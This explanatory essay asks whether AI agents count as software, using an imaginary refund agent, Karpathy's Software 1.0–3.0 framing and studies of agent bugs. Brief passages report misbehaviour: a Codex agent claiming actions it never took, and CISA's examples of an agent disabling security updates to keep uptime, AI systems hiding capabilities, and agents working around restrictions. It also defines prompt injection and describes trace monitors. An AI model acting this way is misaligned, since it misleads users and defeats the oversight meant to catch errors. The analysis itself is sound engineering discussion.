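# Treating AI Agents as Buggy Software: Where the Engineering Analogy Fits and Where It Misleads

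## What does it mean to call an AI agent a program?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary code runs in a loop. The code sends the model some text, carries out whatever action the model's output calls for, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. People use agents to write software, browse the web and deal with customers. When an agent misbehaves, its engineers usually treat it like any other faulty program. They file a bug report, look for the cause, write a patch and add a test.

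Those habits developed around programs that people wrote line by line, and an agent only partly fits that description. It combines code, a very large collection of numbers produced by training, and plain English text. People disagree about whether this mixture counts as software, but describing how it works doesn't require settling that.

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent can call four tools, which are functions outside the model. One looks up an order, one issues a refund, one sends an email, and one writes to a notes file whose contents the agent receives at the start of every later run. The shop's instructions allow a refund of up to the price the customer paid, once the warehouse has received the returned item. The shop is imaginary, but *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on what programming-language research can offer people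 who build agents, uses a very similar refund workflow.

### One step of the loop

The code around the model is called the harness. Programmers write it, now often with an AI model's help. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a single step. The refund agent would work in much the same way.

The harness begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model gets at that step. In Codex this is a list: general instructions, tool definitions, a description of what the agent may do to the user's files, any standing instructions from the user, a few lines about the current directory, and then the request. Each message in the list has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). A tool definition consists of a name, a short description in English and a list of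 the arguments the tool takes. The context doesn't include the tool's code, so a careless description can lead the model to call the tool incorrectly even when the tool works correctly.

Software on the model's side then cuts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, turn the sequence of tokens into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

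p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability would rise to 0.98. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. If the first token begins a call to the order lookup and the second a call to the refund tool, then at a temperature of 1 about 12 in 100 runs on the same input would call the refund tool first.

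Barke and Murali think software engineering still applies to agents despite this randomness. They compare sampling to a thread scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which task runs next. A scheduler's choices are also unpredictable, and programmers get dependable behaviour by limiting what those choices can affect. The comparison is fair, but it depends on something outside the model setting those limits, because an unlucky draw can lead an agent to pay out on an order instead of checking it.

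Once the output is complete, the harness parses it to determine whether it contains a final answer or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model's first output includes a shell tool call that prints the file. Parsing can fail. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bug reports from four agent projects, and the most discussed one concerned a parser. The harness required output in a set format, but the model produced a friendly offer of help, so the program stopped with an error.

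If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Codex sends the whole conversation with each query, so anything that carries over between steps must be in that text or in files and other things the tools can reach. Models can take only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which can omit details. In one report that Chen and colleagues describe, the condensed version left out edits the agent had already made to several files, and the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started.

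### A correct run

A customer writes to the shop that the kettle from order 7316 arrived with a cracked lid, that they have posted it back, and that they would like a refund. The harness puts this message after the shop's instructions, the four tool descriptions and the notes file, and calls the model. The model outputs a request to look up order 7316. The harness matches the tool's name against its list, queries the shop's database and appends the result: one kettle, £42, return received at the warehouse on 11 March, no refund so far.

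The second call to the model produces a request to refund £42 on order 7316. The harness passes this to the payment service and appends the confirmation. The third call produces an email to the address on the order, giving the amount and the date by which the money should arrive. The fourth produces a line for the notes file, recording a full refund on order 7316 for a cracked lid. The fifth produces a short closing message and no tool call, so the harness stops. That makes five calls to the model and four to the tools. The lookup only read data, while the other three tool calls changed the shop's bank balance, the customer's inbox and the agent's own file.

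No line of code in the system specifies that the refund comes after the lookup. In a conventional refund program, a programmer would have written that sequence, and one could find it in the source code. Chen and colleagues describe the difference in terms of control flow, the order in which a program's steps happen. Traditional software has its control flow set in advance, while an agent's is determined during the run, as the harness responds to each output from the model. The shop's instructions and the model's training both make the right order likely, but nobody at the shop can inspect how the training does so.

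### Software 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

The best-known vocabulary for this mixture comes from Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla. His 2017 essay "Software 2.0" describes conventional software, or Software 1.0, as "explicit instructions to the computer written by a programmer" (quoted in Boykis's response, *Data ex machina*, 2017). In Software 2.0, people instead specify what a good program would do, for instance with a dataset of inputs and desired outputs, and then use computing power to search for a program that fits. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's lecture notes, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), this search is feasible because it stays within a continuous region of possible programs, where an algorithm can repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error.

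Karpathy compared training a network to compiling, in which a tool translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. In the passage of his essay quoted by Willison (2022), the source code of Software 2.0 is the dataset together with the rough design of the network. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished set of weights. Most development work then goes into collecting and cleaning data.

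This accurately describes who does what, but the comparison with a compiler is looser. A compiler follows the definition of a programming language, so a programmer can say what a given line of source will do and can usually trace wrong behaviour back to a line. Training has no such definition. If developers add a thousand examples of courteous refusals to the dataset, weights shift throughout the network, and the developers have to run the resulting model to find out what else has changed.

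The part of a language model that people write can be very short. In *microgpt*, Karpathy presents a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small language model, and he describes everything beyond those lines as a matter of efficiency. In *nanochat*, Willison describes a fuller project that covers training, running the model and a web page to chat with it in about 8,000 lines. An engineer could read every line of either project without learning how the trained model would answer a customer asking for a refund.

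Software 3.0 followed in June 2025. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a keynote at a San Francisco event for startups, Karpathy (2025) described language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English, with the prompt as the program. A year later, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) also counted tools, examples and memory as part of the program. It treated the model as an interpreter, which in ordinary computing is a program that carries out another program directly. A language model drafted the summary from a public conversation, and Karpathy read it through before posting it.

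The summary's example is the installation of OpenClaw, an agent program. An installer that supports many kinds of computer is usually a long script with a branch for each case. OpenClaw's installer was a block of text to paste into an agent, which would inspect the machine and handle errors as they came up. The summary calls this sort of program "less precise, but more adaptive". The shop's sentence about returned items is a program in the same sense. By this account, the customer's message is arguably part of the program too, because it sits in the same context and the same interpreter processes it.

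In practice the three kinds of software coexist, although the version numbers suggest that each replaces the one before. According to Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Karpathy's talk included a diagram of the three side by side, with the newest taking over parts of the older two. Wang differs from Karpathy on emphasis, arguing that Software 3.0 is more usefully defined as 1.0 plus 2.0, code and models working together, and that prompts alone are too narrow a definition. Wang's definition suits agents better, because a prompt cannot issue a refund without a harness.

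The refund agent has parts of every kind:

| Part of the refund agent | Where it comes from | Karpathy's label |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, including the code behind the tools | Programmers write it | Software 1.0 |
| Weights | Training produces them from data | Software 2.0 |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | The shop's staff write them in English | Software 3.0 |
| Notes file | The agent writes it during its runs | Software 3.0 |
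| Customer's message and tool results | They arrive from outside during a run | Software 3.0 |

Barke and Murali describe the agent's program as "scattered across prompts, tools, memories, workflows, and execution traces". Each piece can pass inspection while the combination fails. In one of their examples, a reasonable prompt directs the agent to issue refunds and the tools all work, but none of them shows whether the item has been returned.

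It is harder to establish how often failures arise from the interaction between the model and the harness. Chen and colleagues examined 3,037 well-discussed bug reports from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, all involving a call to a model. They judged that 255 of them (8.4%) depended on both a particular model output and how the harness handled it. The rest were more ordinary, like the bug Bolin mentions in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order and so could not reuse earlier computation. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to debug agents by the usual methods. But people who file reports with a harness project mostly report problems with the harness, and a customer who gets a wrong refund from a shop's agent won't open an issue on GitHub, so the share may well be different among the failures a shop sees.

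### Faults, failures and specifications

Software engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the system, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour people see when the fault takes effect. If the payment service takes amounts in pence and the harness sends them in pounds, the fault is present from the day the shop switches the agent on, but the failure occurs when the customer with the £42 kettle receives 42p. If the tools omit the return status, the fault is a mismatch between the tools and the instructions, and the shop may not notice it until somebody asks for a refund and keeps the goods.

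An engineer needs a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do, to call either outcome wrong. Barke and Murali give one for refunds. Before the agent runs the refund tool, it must have established that the order exists, the item is eligible, the return has arrived and the amount is valid, and it must have any confirmation the shop requires. A simple check on the call can test part of this, such as whether the amount is above zero and no higher than the order total. The rest depends on what happened earlier in the run, so an engineer needs the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, to check it.

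Barke and Murali illustrate this with an agent that looks up order 4821, checks the returns policy and then calls for a refund of 127. The call has the right form, but the trace contains a lookup result showing that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. A monitor that reads the trace therefore blocks the refund, and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return. The agent's own closing message cannot replace the trace. In a Codex report collected by Chen and colleagues, the agent fluently described starting a development server, opening the browser's developer tools and watching the network traffic. The harness had no record of those tool calls, and the user had never given the agent access to the tools.

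A test oracle determines whether a test's outcome is right. The oracle for a refund amount is simple because a few lines of code can compare the amount with the price paid. The email is harder to check because it has countless acceptable wordings, and one that promises the money a week too early reads as smoothly as a correct one. Chen and colleagues found that silent errors, in which the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong, were the largest group in their collection, at 108 of the 255. These errors produced no crash or warning, and the evidence was often in the trace or the changed files.

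An older term, self-modifying code, fits the notes file. Self-modifying code changes its own instructions while it runs, and it was common on some early computers. EDSAC, which ran its first programs at Cambridge in 1949, kept instructions and data in the same memory, and each instruction that used a number gave the address of the memory cell that held it. To add up a hundred numbers in cells 200 to 299, a programmer could write a single instruction to add the contents of cell 200. Further instructions then fetched that instruction as though it were a number, raised its address by one and put it back. On the next pass, the instruction added the contents of cell 201. Later machines had index registers, which hold the changing address separately, and programmers largely stopped using this technique.

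The refund agent can do something similar. If it writes in its notes that customers with cracked lids need not send the kettle back, that line will be in the context of the next run and may work as an instruction, though nobody at the shop wrote it. In a post that Wang reproduces, Karpathy contrasts this kind of learning with training, which changes the weights, whereas here the model would be "writing a book for itself". The EDSAC programmer at least wrote the rule that changed the instruction, and could list in advance every form it would take. Methods for analysing a program generally assume that it stays fixed until it runs, and Barke and Murali count this among the assumptions of programming-language research that do not carry over cleanly to agents.

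## Why do some people class AI as software and others refuse to?

There is a case for calling the refund agent software, since it runs on ordinary computers under code that programmers wrote. The people who object mostly worry about what listeners conclude from the word. A shop manager who hears that the software paid out a refund by mistake will expect someone to find the faulty line, fix it and promise that the mistake won't happen again. Those expectations could be wrong even if "software" is the correct word, and much of the debate confuses the two issues.

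### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

In *AI Is Not Software*, written for a general audience, Manheim (2024) argues against calling AI software. By software, Manheim means something close to Karpathy's Software 1.0. Such a program fails in ways "entirely determined by the human's instructions", Manheim writes, and anyone with the source code can change it. Programmers also write unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one part of the program gives the expected result in a case chosen in advance.

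By contrast, training "grows" a generative model, in Manheim's word, and no person chose or even looked at the resulting weights. When the model does something unwanted, developers usually train it a little further or change the prompt rather than go back to the data and the training algorithm, which are the nearest things it has to source code. Manheim adds that a new model's features aren't requested and built one by one, so developers measure it against benchmarks and expect it to get some things wrong.

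Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly wrote in 2025 that generative AI is opaque in a way that "fundamentally differs from traditional software". In his example of traditional software, a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

*Agentic Software* (2026) defines a traditional software system as a triple S = (C, D, E), where C is the computing resources, D is a set of deterministic decision rules in source code, and E is the environment that applies those rules to inputs. People must write all of D before the system receives any input. To fix a bug, somebody works out what has to change, finds the right place in D, edits it without breaking anything else, and checks the result. The refund agent's harness has a D, and a programmer could find the line in it that confuses pounds with pence, but no line there specifies the agent's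 habit of looking up an order before refunding it. The definition covers only traditional software, so it doesn't rule out other kinds.

Manheim also argues that many things on a computer, such as wedding photos and video meetings, aren't software. If a meeting goes badly, nobody can alter the inputs and rerun it, so the participants have to meet again and persuade each other. This argument is weaker than the one about training because, as one commenter pointed out, weights are active in a way that photos aren't. People run weights on other data, much as they would run a function.

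### Inference as executed code

In the longest rebuttal under Manheim's essay, a commenter defines software more broadly, as the instructions and data that govern how a computer turns input into output. Manheim had written that a running model isn't executing code that produces its output. The commenter replied that it is "quite literally executing code to produce the output", because software carries out the calculations with the weights and even supplies the random numbers for sampling.

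The commenter then disputes the other supposed differences. A program that generates random numbers is still software, and so is one whose code or data no person wrote. Ordinary bugs often come from how code interacts with a particular input or piece of hardware. In a buffer overflow, for example, an input too long for its allotted memory overwrites whatever is stored next to it. People can also write unit tests for a model if they fix the temperature and the random seed (the number from which a program derives its random draws). In response to the idea that a failed test shows the software is wrong and somebody should fix it, the commenter wrote, "I wish the world worked like this." Sometimes the test is wrong, and often there is no test.

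The rebuttal seems right about the definition. Another commenter noted that a programmer could write all the weights into a program as constants, which would leave no separate data file. But settling the definition doesn't help the shop much. If the agent refunds £42 to a customer who kept the kettle, an engineer could in principle check each of the model's calculations and find that the computer did them all correctly, without learning why the agent issued the refund.

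A commenter called gjm, also responding to Manheim's essay, addressed both points by saying that AI is software in roughly the sense that a person is chemistry. Human bodies run on chemical processes, and chemical remedies sometimes work, as when a drug slows the brain's reuptake of serotonin. Similarly, engineers can sometimes steady an unstable training run by changing the code. In both cases, gjm adds, the usual explanation of why the remedy works tends to be oversimplified or wrong. Chemistry also rarely helps much in explaining why a person did something.

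In a follow-up a few weeks later, David Manheim called this the best response to the essay and conceded that "in that sense, I was wrong". He still argued, on grounds of usefulness, that people shouldn't think about AI in terms of software, just as they don't think about humans in terms of chemistry. The commenter who wrote the long rebuttal also appealed to usefulness, arguing that everyone understands software can break or be misused, so calling AI software keeps a conversation on concrete and possibly fixable problems, while people who reject the word drift into "dorm room philosophy debates". Neither offers much evidence beyond their own experience of such conversations.

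The same move appears in politics. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen tweeted that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". According to Fortune (2024), Amodei answered that everything in the world can count as math. A description can be true but too general to support the conclusion someone draws from it. It is more useful to check whether each conclusion people draw about ordinary software also holds for an AI system.

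### Beliefs about bugs

An essay from 2025, written for people outside the field, lists conclusions of this kind. On frontpage, a mirror of the discussion site Hacker News, it appears as "Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI". Its author thinks the software industry has spent forty years teaching the public that bugs can do serious harm and that engineers can fix them, and that the second lesson misleads people about systems like ChatGPT. The beliefs are:

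- Mistakes in the code cause a program's vulnerabilities.
- Careful analysis of the code will find the bug.
- Once somebody has fixed a bug, it won't come back.
- The same code does the same thing every time it runs.
- Developers who start with a specification can build software that meets it.
- Software becomes more reliable as it gets older.

The author's case against the first two is partly about size. A program with hundreds of thousands of lines takes up around 50 megabytes. FineWeb, a popular training dataset, contains about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. The author argues that bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of a large part of the data, so nobody can trace a mistake back to the passages that caused it. This argument applies to the model but not necessarily to the whole agent. Most of the bug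 reports that Chen and colleagues examined described more ordinary faults, and reading the code is still the right place to start with those.

Retraining a model may stop the unwanted behaviour on every prompt the developers try, but another prompt may bring it back. How often that happens is an empirical question. The author grants that a model will technically respond the same way to exactly the same prompt, which is true if the random draws are also the same. In practice, an extra question mark or a missing capital letter can change the answer, and two of the shop's customers are unlikely to describe a cracked lid identically.

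The belief about specifications is wrong in two ways. Developers can train a model to meet narrow, testable aims such as writing code, but they can't guarantee that it will never advise a user to commit a crime. The model may also do things nobody specified. The author says that, months after a release, members of the public often discover abilities the developers didn't know about, such as skill at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photo was taken.

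Readers on frontpage mostly argued about whether the last belief is true even of ordinary software. Some said that attempted fixes often make code worse. Others said that old programs look good only because people threw the bad ones away. The author explained that the comparison was between code that has been in use for twenty years and code that has existed for twenty minutes. An engineer who works on industrial machines gave the most useful answer. When a thirty-year-old machine stops, this engineer looks for a worn switch or a crushed cable, because "The code didn't change spontaneously". When a machine has been on the factory floor for only a month, the more likely cause is a situation that nobody tested. This reasoning assumes that the code stays the same and the machine keeps doing the same job. Neither condition holds for the refund agent, which adds to its own notes file and keeps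 getting new kinds of messages from customers.

### Ordinary software that breaks the same rules

In a note for technical readers, the 2025 essay says that these claims break down for distributed systems (several computers working together over a network), parallel code (which does several things at once), and complicated interactions between software and people. This exempts a lot of ordinary software, because most big online services are distributed systems.

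In *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, Spring and Bawa argue that existing methods of software testing also suit AI. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine in which a software flaw led to several deaths in 1986. The flaw was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Race conditions are often hard to reproduce, and engineers can struggle to tell which lines of code to change. Small changes in input to ordinary software can also have serious effects. In 2021 the popular web server NGINX had a vulnerability that could give an attacker control of the machine if a few bytes arriving from the network were changed.

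Spring and Bawa go too far when they cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to support the claim that software is "fundamentally probabilistic". The theorem rules out any general procedure that could decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It applies even to completely deterministic programs, so it can't show that software is probabilistic. It also doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular program.

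Race conditions are better evidence, because they show that rerunning ordinary code and reading it carefully can fail to reveal a bug. But an engineer who finds a race can usually add a lock, which makes one operation wait for the other, and explain why the two will not overlap again. Developers who retrain a model have no comparable explanation of why the new weights will produce the right behavior.

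### What carries over

Despite these differences, engineers can still use many of their usual methods. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, follows the usual stages of setting requirements, designing and building a system, and gathering evidence that it still works. Some familiar tasks, such as updating software, become harder. In one system the survey describes, agents ran for so long that an update could reach them mid-task.

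Barke and Murali think most of the methods they propose already exist in programming-language research and only need adapting. Besides the thread scheduler, they compare sampling to a garbage collector, which reclaims memory at moments the programmer doesn't choose. Programmers can rely on a garbage collector because it must never reclaim memory that is still in use, whenever it runs. Sampling has no such guarantee built in, because the exponential in the formula for token probabilities is always greater than zero. Every token therefore has some chance of appearing, including the one that begins an unwanted refund. The guarantee has to come from something outside the model, such as the monitor that blocked the refund on order 4821.

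They name three assumptions that do not carry over cleanly. The first is that a program stays fixed until it runs, which the notes file already violates. The second is that the basic conditions in a rule have definite answers. Code can settle whether a refund exceeds the price, but a fallible model may have to decide whether food is "rotten". The third is that a run has a single correct description. Suppose a rule forbids agents to acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between, and an agent hands a resource it holds to a sub-agent. One log may record the release before the sub-agent starts and another after the sub-agent finishes, so the run obeys the rule according to the first log but breaks it according to the second.

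A commenter under Manheim's essay pointed out that engineers build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. Tesla's Cybertruck has two steering motors, each with its own controller, so that one side can fail without the driver losing control. If each side failed on one drive in a thousand, and the failures were independent, both would fail on one drive in a million. The commenter expects engineers to surround AI models with similar safeguards. Manheim replied that the same methods work for factories and construction projects, so their usefulness doesn't show that AI is software, and that engineers still have to learn how AI systems in particular fail. Two copies of one model reading the same misleading email, for example, are likely to make the same mistake, so the one-in-a-million figure wouldn't apply to them.

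CISA's original argument, from August 2023, was mainly about attackers. Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system" in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Secure by design means a manufacturer treats its customers' security as a core requirement throughout the product's life, and sells one that is secure with little or no extra configuration. Much of their advice concerns parts of AI systems that everyone agrees are software. For instance, systems that open model files should protect against running untrusted code from those files.

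Lai and Spring accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as inputs that cause a car to misread the road. They argue that these matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the underlying computer has no need to fool the model. Securing the rest of the system first makes sense when breaking in is easier than fooling the model, but with an agent it may not be. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into material the agent reads, and the model follows it as though it were an instruction from its user. Anyone who can write to the shop can attempt this.

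CISA and five other agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They still call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems", because AI runs on software and hardware, communicates over networks and so faces many of the same threats. But they also warn of risks beyond those of traditional software, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. An agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical. One told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots, and some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities. Classing agents as IT systems gives organisations good reason to keep passwords, access limits and monitoring in place, though an agent may still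 look for a way around them.

### Inferences to test

The uptime example calls into question the assumption that a program isn't trying to achieve anything through its errors. Nobody supposes, for instance, that a payment program has a goal in confusing pounds with pence. This assumption is so familiar that the 2025 list leaves it out. The table lists it with four others that engineers bring from ordinary software.

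| Inference | What engineers do if it holds | Reason for doubt with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are in the code | Read the code to find the cause | Weights and English instructions also shape behaviour |
| Runs repeat | Rerun a failure to study it | Sampling and small changes in wording can alter the result |
| Fixes last | Close the bug report once the test passes | The behaviour may return on a prompt nobody tested |
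| The program stays fixed | Rely on tests from before release | The agent can write text that changes its later runs |
| Failures have no aim | Treat each failure as an accident | The agent may get around a restriction in order to finish its task |

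## What counts as a bug when the correct behaviour was never written down?

All five inferences in the table assume that an engineer can recognise a failure. With the refund agent, that is often hard. The shop's instructions specify when a refund is due and how large it may be, but not whether the agent may apologise for the cracked lid, offer a replacement kettle, or mention that other customers have complained about the same lid.

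Many ordinary programs also lack a full specification. Engineers can still identify bugs in them, partly because some expectations apply to nearly every program, such as not crashing, and partly because they can often work out the right output for a given input and compare it with the actual output. Testers use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether an outcome is right. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that this problem is especially acute for agents because correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued".

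### Many acceptable outputs

A point-valued test has one right answer. For example, the lookup tool must return a price of £42 for order 7316. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent may answer the same query differently from run to run, and that all the answers may be acceptable. What is acceptable can also depend on who asks, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different replies. A test for an agent has to accept this variation and still catch real failures.

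A little notation helps here. Let x be the situation the agent faces, y a complete run, and A(x) the set of runs the shop would accept. Sampling gives each possible run a probability p(y | x), so the chance of a failure is

P(failure | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y outside A(x)

In a deterministic program, a single run has probability 1, so the sum is either 0 or 1, and the program either has the bug on that input or doesn't. With an agent, the sum can fall anywhere in between. Suppose 97% of runs on the kettle message end with the right refund and a polite email, 2% promise the money a week too early, and 1% skip the refund. The chance of failure is 3%. Before calling that a bug, the shop has to decide which runs belong in A(x) and what failure rate it will accept.

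Some requirements can't be expressed as a set of acceptable runs. Suppose the agent adds a £5 voucher to one refund in three, for no reason connected with the case. The shop would accept any one of these runs, with or without the voucher. But if the vouchers went mostly to customers with certain surnames, the shop would have a serious problem that no single trace could reveal. Barke and Murali's list of possible specifications includes a simpler requirement on the distribution of runs: the probability of reaching an unsafe state must stay below a chosen limit.

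Testers have partial ways around the missing oracle. In metamorphic testing, which Huo and colleagues recommend adapting to agents, an engineer checks how outputs relate to each other. For example, adding a spelling mistake to the kettle message should not change the refund decision, and the engineer can check this without knowing the ideal reply. However, an agent that wrongly refuses every refund would pass this test. Some benchmarks instead check the outside system, such as the shop's database, after a run. This works well for the refund but leaves the wording of the email unchecked.

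### Bugs that need both the model and the harness

These difficulties appear in the 255 reports of what Chen and colleagues call agent-reactive bugs, where the failure occurs only when the model produces a particular output and the harness mishandles it.

The researchers began with all 32,373 issues opened on GitHub for Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI up to April 2026. Keyword filters removed feature requests, questions and other posts that weren't bug reports, which left 18,161. Removing bugs that occur before any call to a model, such as failed installations, left 11,288, of which 3,037 had enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers then read these and judged whether each failure depended on a specific response from the model. They developed their categories on a shared sample of 5% and divided the rest between them, so most of the reports were labelled by only one of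 them, although they discussed the doubtful cases.

Besides the 108 silent errors, the collection contains 71 crashes, 34 cases where an error message replaced the normal reply, 33 loops where the agent kept repeating a failed action, and 9 hangs.

One of the clearest cases is issue 668 in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. CrewAI has a tool that lets one agent ask another a question, and the tool requires the other agent's name. In this case, the model called the tool without the name. The harness substituted None, Python's placeholder for a missing value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool's code then tried to check how the name began, which only works on text, so the user received the message "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'".

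The model mistakenly omitted a required argument. Running the tool without it was also a mistake by ordinary programming standards, and a short check would have caught the omission. Correcting either mistake would have prevented this failure.

What users see also depends heavily on the harness. When a model supplied unexpected arguments to a tool, 11 of the 12 LangChain reports described a crash, because LangChain often passes on the underlying Python error. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 reports described a retry loop. Sometimes the model has done nothing wrong. In one Gemini-CLI report, the model wrote a valid description of a code change, but the shell treated the words between backticks in the description as a command and dropped them. Programmers have long made the same quoting mistake with text that people type.

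Failures that owe more to the model tend to be silent more often. The errors were silent in 54 of the 67 reports in which the model ignored its instructions, and in 18 of the 20 in which it made up an action or a fact. The output in these cases was fluent and had the right form, so the harness did not reject it.

### Where the fix belongs

Users and developers often disagree about what to repair. In 168 of the 255 reports, users either wrote a patch for the harness or complained about it. Developers merged a harness fix in 62 cases and attributed the problem to the model in 39. In another 116 they joined the discussion without settling where the fix should go, and in the remaining 38 they didn't take part.

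Chen and colleagues found 19 direct conflicts, in which users wanted the harness changed and a developer said the model had to improve. In one, Codex had overwritten a user's edits to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record the file's version and check it before applying the model's changes. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In another, the agent said it was continuing and would report back when it finished, but the run had already ended. A user asked for a notification whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and the developer saw little to do beyond further training.

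The users have a good argument in the overwriting case, since a version check doesn't depend on what the model outputs. The case of the unkept promise is harder because neither a promise to continue nor a closing message contains a tool call. Both therefore end the run, and the harness can tell them apart only by interpreting the text.

These disputes also affect what people count as a bug. A maintainer who attributes a failure to the model moves it from the harness project, where somebody could write a patch and a test, to training, where a single report may have no visible effect.

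### How many agent bugs are ordinary code defects?

Two other collections from 2026 suggest that most of them are. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 385 faults from 40 open-source projects. The largest group, 155 faults, concerned infrastructure and reliability, including incompatible library versions and poor error handling. Only 24 faults, or 6.8%, showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or departing from its role. These shares are approximate because the published categories don't add up to 385. Even the group labelled "agent reasoning and control" includes a wrong file path in a configuration and several miscounts of tokens.

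In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. They excluded the framework developers' own GitHub projects to study agents that other people had built. Logic bugs, such as a missing condition or the wrong function, were the most common type, at 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Bugs in prompting the model, parsing its output or asking it for something it can't do made up 15.8% on Stack Overflow and 8.4% on GitHub. Crashes were the most common effect on both sites.

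By these figures, more than four in five agent bugs are ordinary defects in code or configuration, but both collections favour bugs of that kind. Shah and colleagues drew on closed reports and merged patches, and filtered out problems that nobody could reproduce. Islam and colleagues discarded Stack Overflow posts with too little code. If the refund agent promises the money too early in one run in fifty, the failure may never lead to a patch, a reproducible report or a question on a programming forum.

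In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) examined 409 fixed bugs and excluded what they call task-level failures, in which an agent misses its objective although the code works as intended. This exclusion is sensible for people who maintain a framework and don't control which model it runs. The shop can't exclude these failures, because a customer who gets no refund won't care which component was responsible. The three studies are good evidence that engineers still need to debug code, but much weaker evidence about the failures a shop's customers meet.

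### Rules over traces

Much of the refund agent's correct behaviour can in fact be written down. Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool, which checks a customer's identity by sending a code to the phone number on the order. The shop then adopts two rules:

- **Identity rule:** the agent may refund an order only after the identity check for that order has succeeded.
- **Price rule:** the refunds on an order may never add up to more than the customer paid.

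If a trace is a list of events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, the rules become:

Identity: if eᵢ = refund(o, a), then eⱼ = verified(o) for some j < i

Price: for every order o, Σ a over all events refund(o, a) ≤ price(o)

Barke and Murali list closely related rules, such as authenticating a customer before retrieving an order and keeping an agent's spending within a budget. A monitor like the one that blocked the refund on order 4821 can enforce both.

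Suppose the customer passes the identity check and the agent refunds £42 on order 7316. The agent then looks up order 7290, which belongs to somebody else, and emails the first customer the second customer's name and home address. Both rules still hold, because the agent verified the customer before paying and paid no more than the price, and neither rule covers lookups or emails. Barke and Murali give a similar example, in which an agent must read an email before answering it. The agent reads the email, leaks a password and sends the answer without breaking the rule.

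An agent that ignores every customer would also satisfy both rules, because it never issues a refund. To rule this out, the shop has to require something to happen, preferably by a deadline, so that a monitor can tell when the agent has missed it. Also, if the shop keeps a separate trace for each run, a customer who writes in twice could receive £42 each time without either trace breaking the price rule. Keeping one trace per order would solve that problem.

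Barke and Murali suggest reducing such gaps by blocking everything that the specification doesn't explicitly allow. With a list of permitted actions, the harness could refuse the lookup of order 7290 during a conversation about order 7316. The list would be less useful if the other customer's address were already in the notes file, because the agent could leak it in a confirmation email, which it is allowed to send. A person or a second model would have to judge the email's content, but Barke and Murali call conditions that a model judges "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust".

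### One run, two verdicts

A monitor checks a log of the run, and somebody has to decide what goes into the log. The earlier problem of an agent passing a resource to a sub-agent arises from this decision. Suppose an agent must lock an order's record before changing it, so that two agents can't refund the same order at once. The rule is that nobody may lock a record twice without unlocking it in between. The main agent locks the record for order 7316 and then hands the job to a sub-agent.

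| What happens | Log that treats the handover as an unlock | Log that treats the main agent as keeping its lock |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent takes the record | lock | lock |
| Main agent hands over the job | unlock | no entry |
| Sub-agent starts on the record | lock | lock |
| Sub-agent finishes | unlock | unlock |
| Main agent closes the case | no entry | unlock |
| Verdict | Obeys the rule | Breaks the rule at the second lock |

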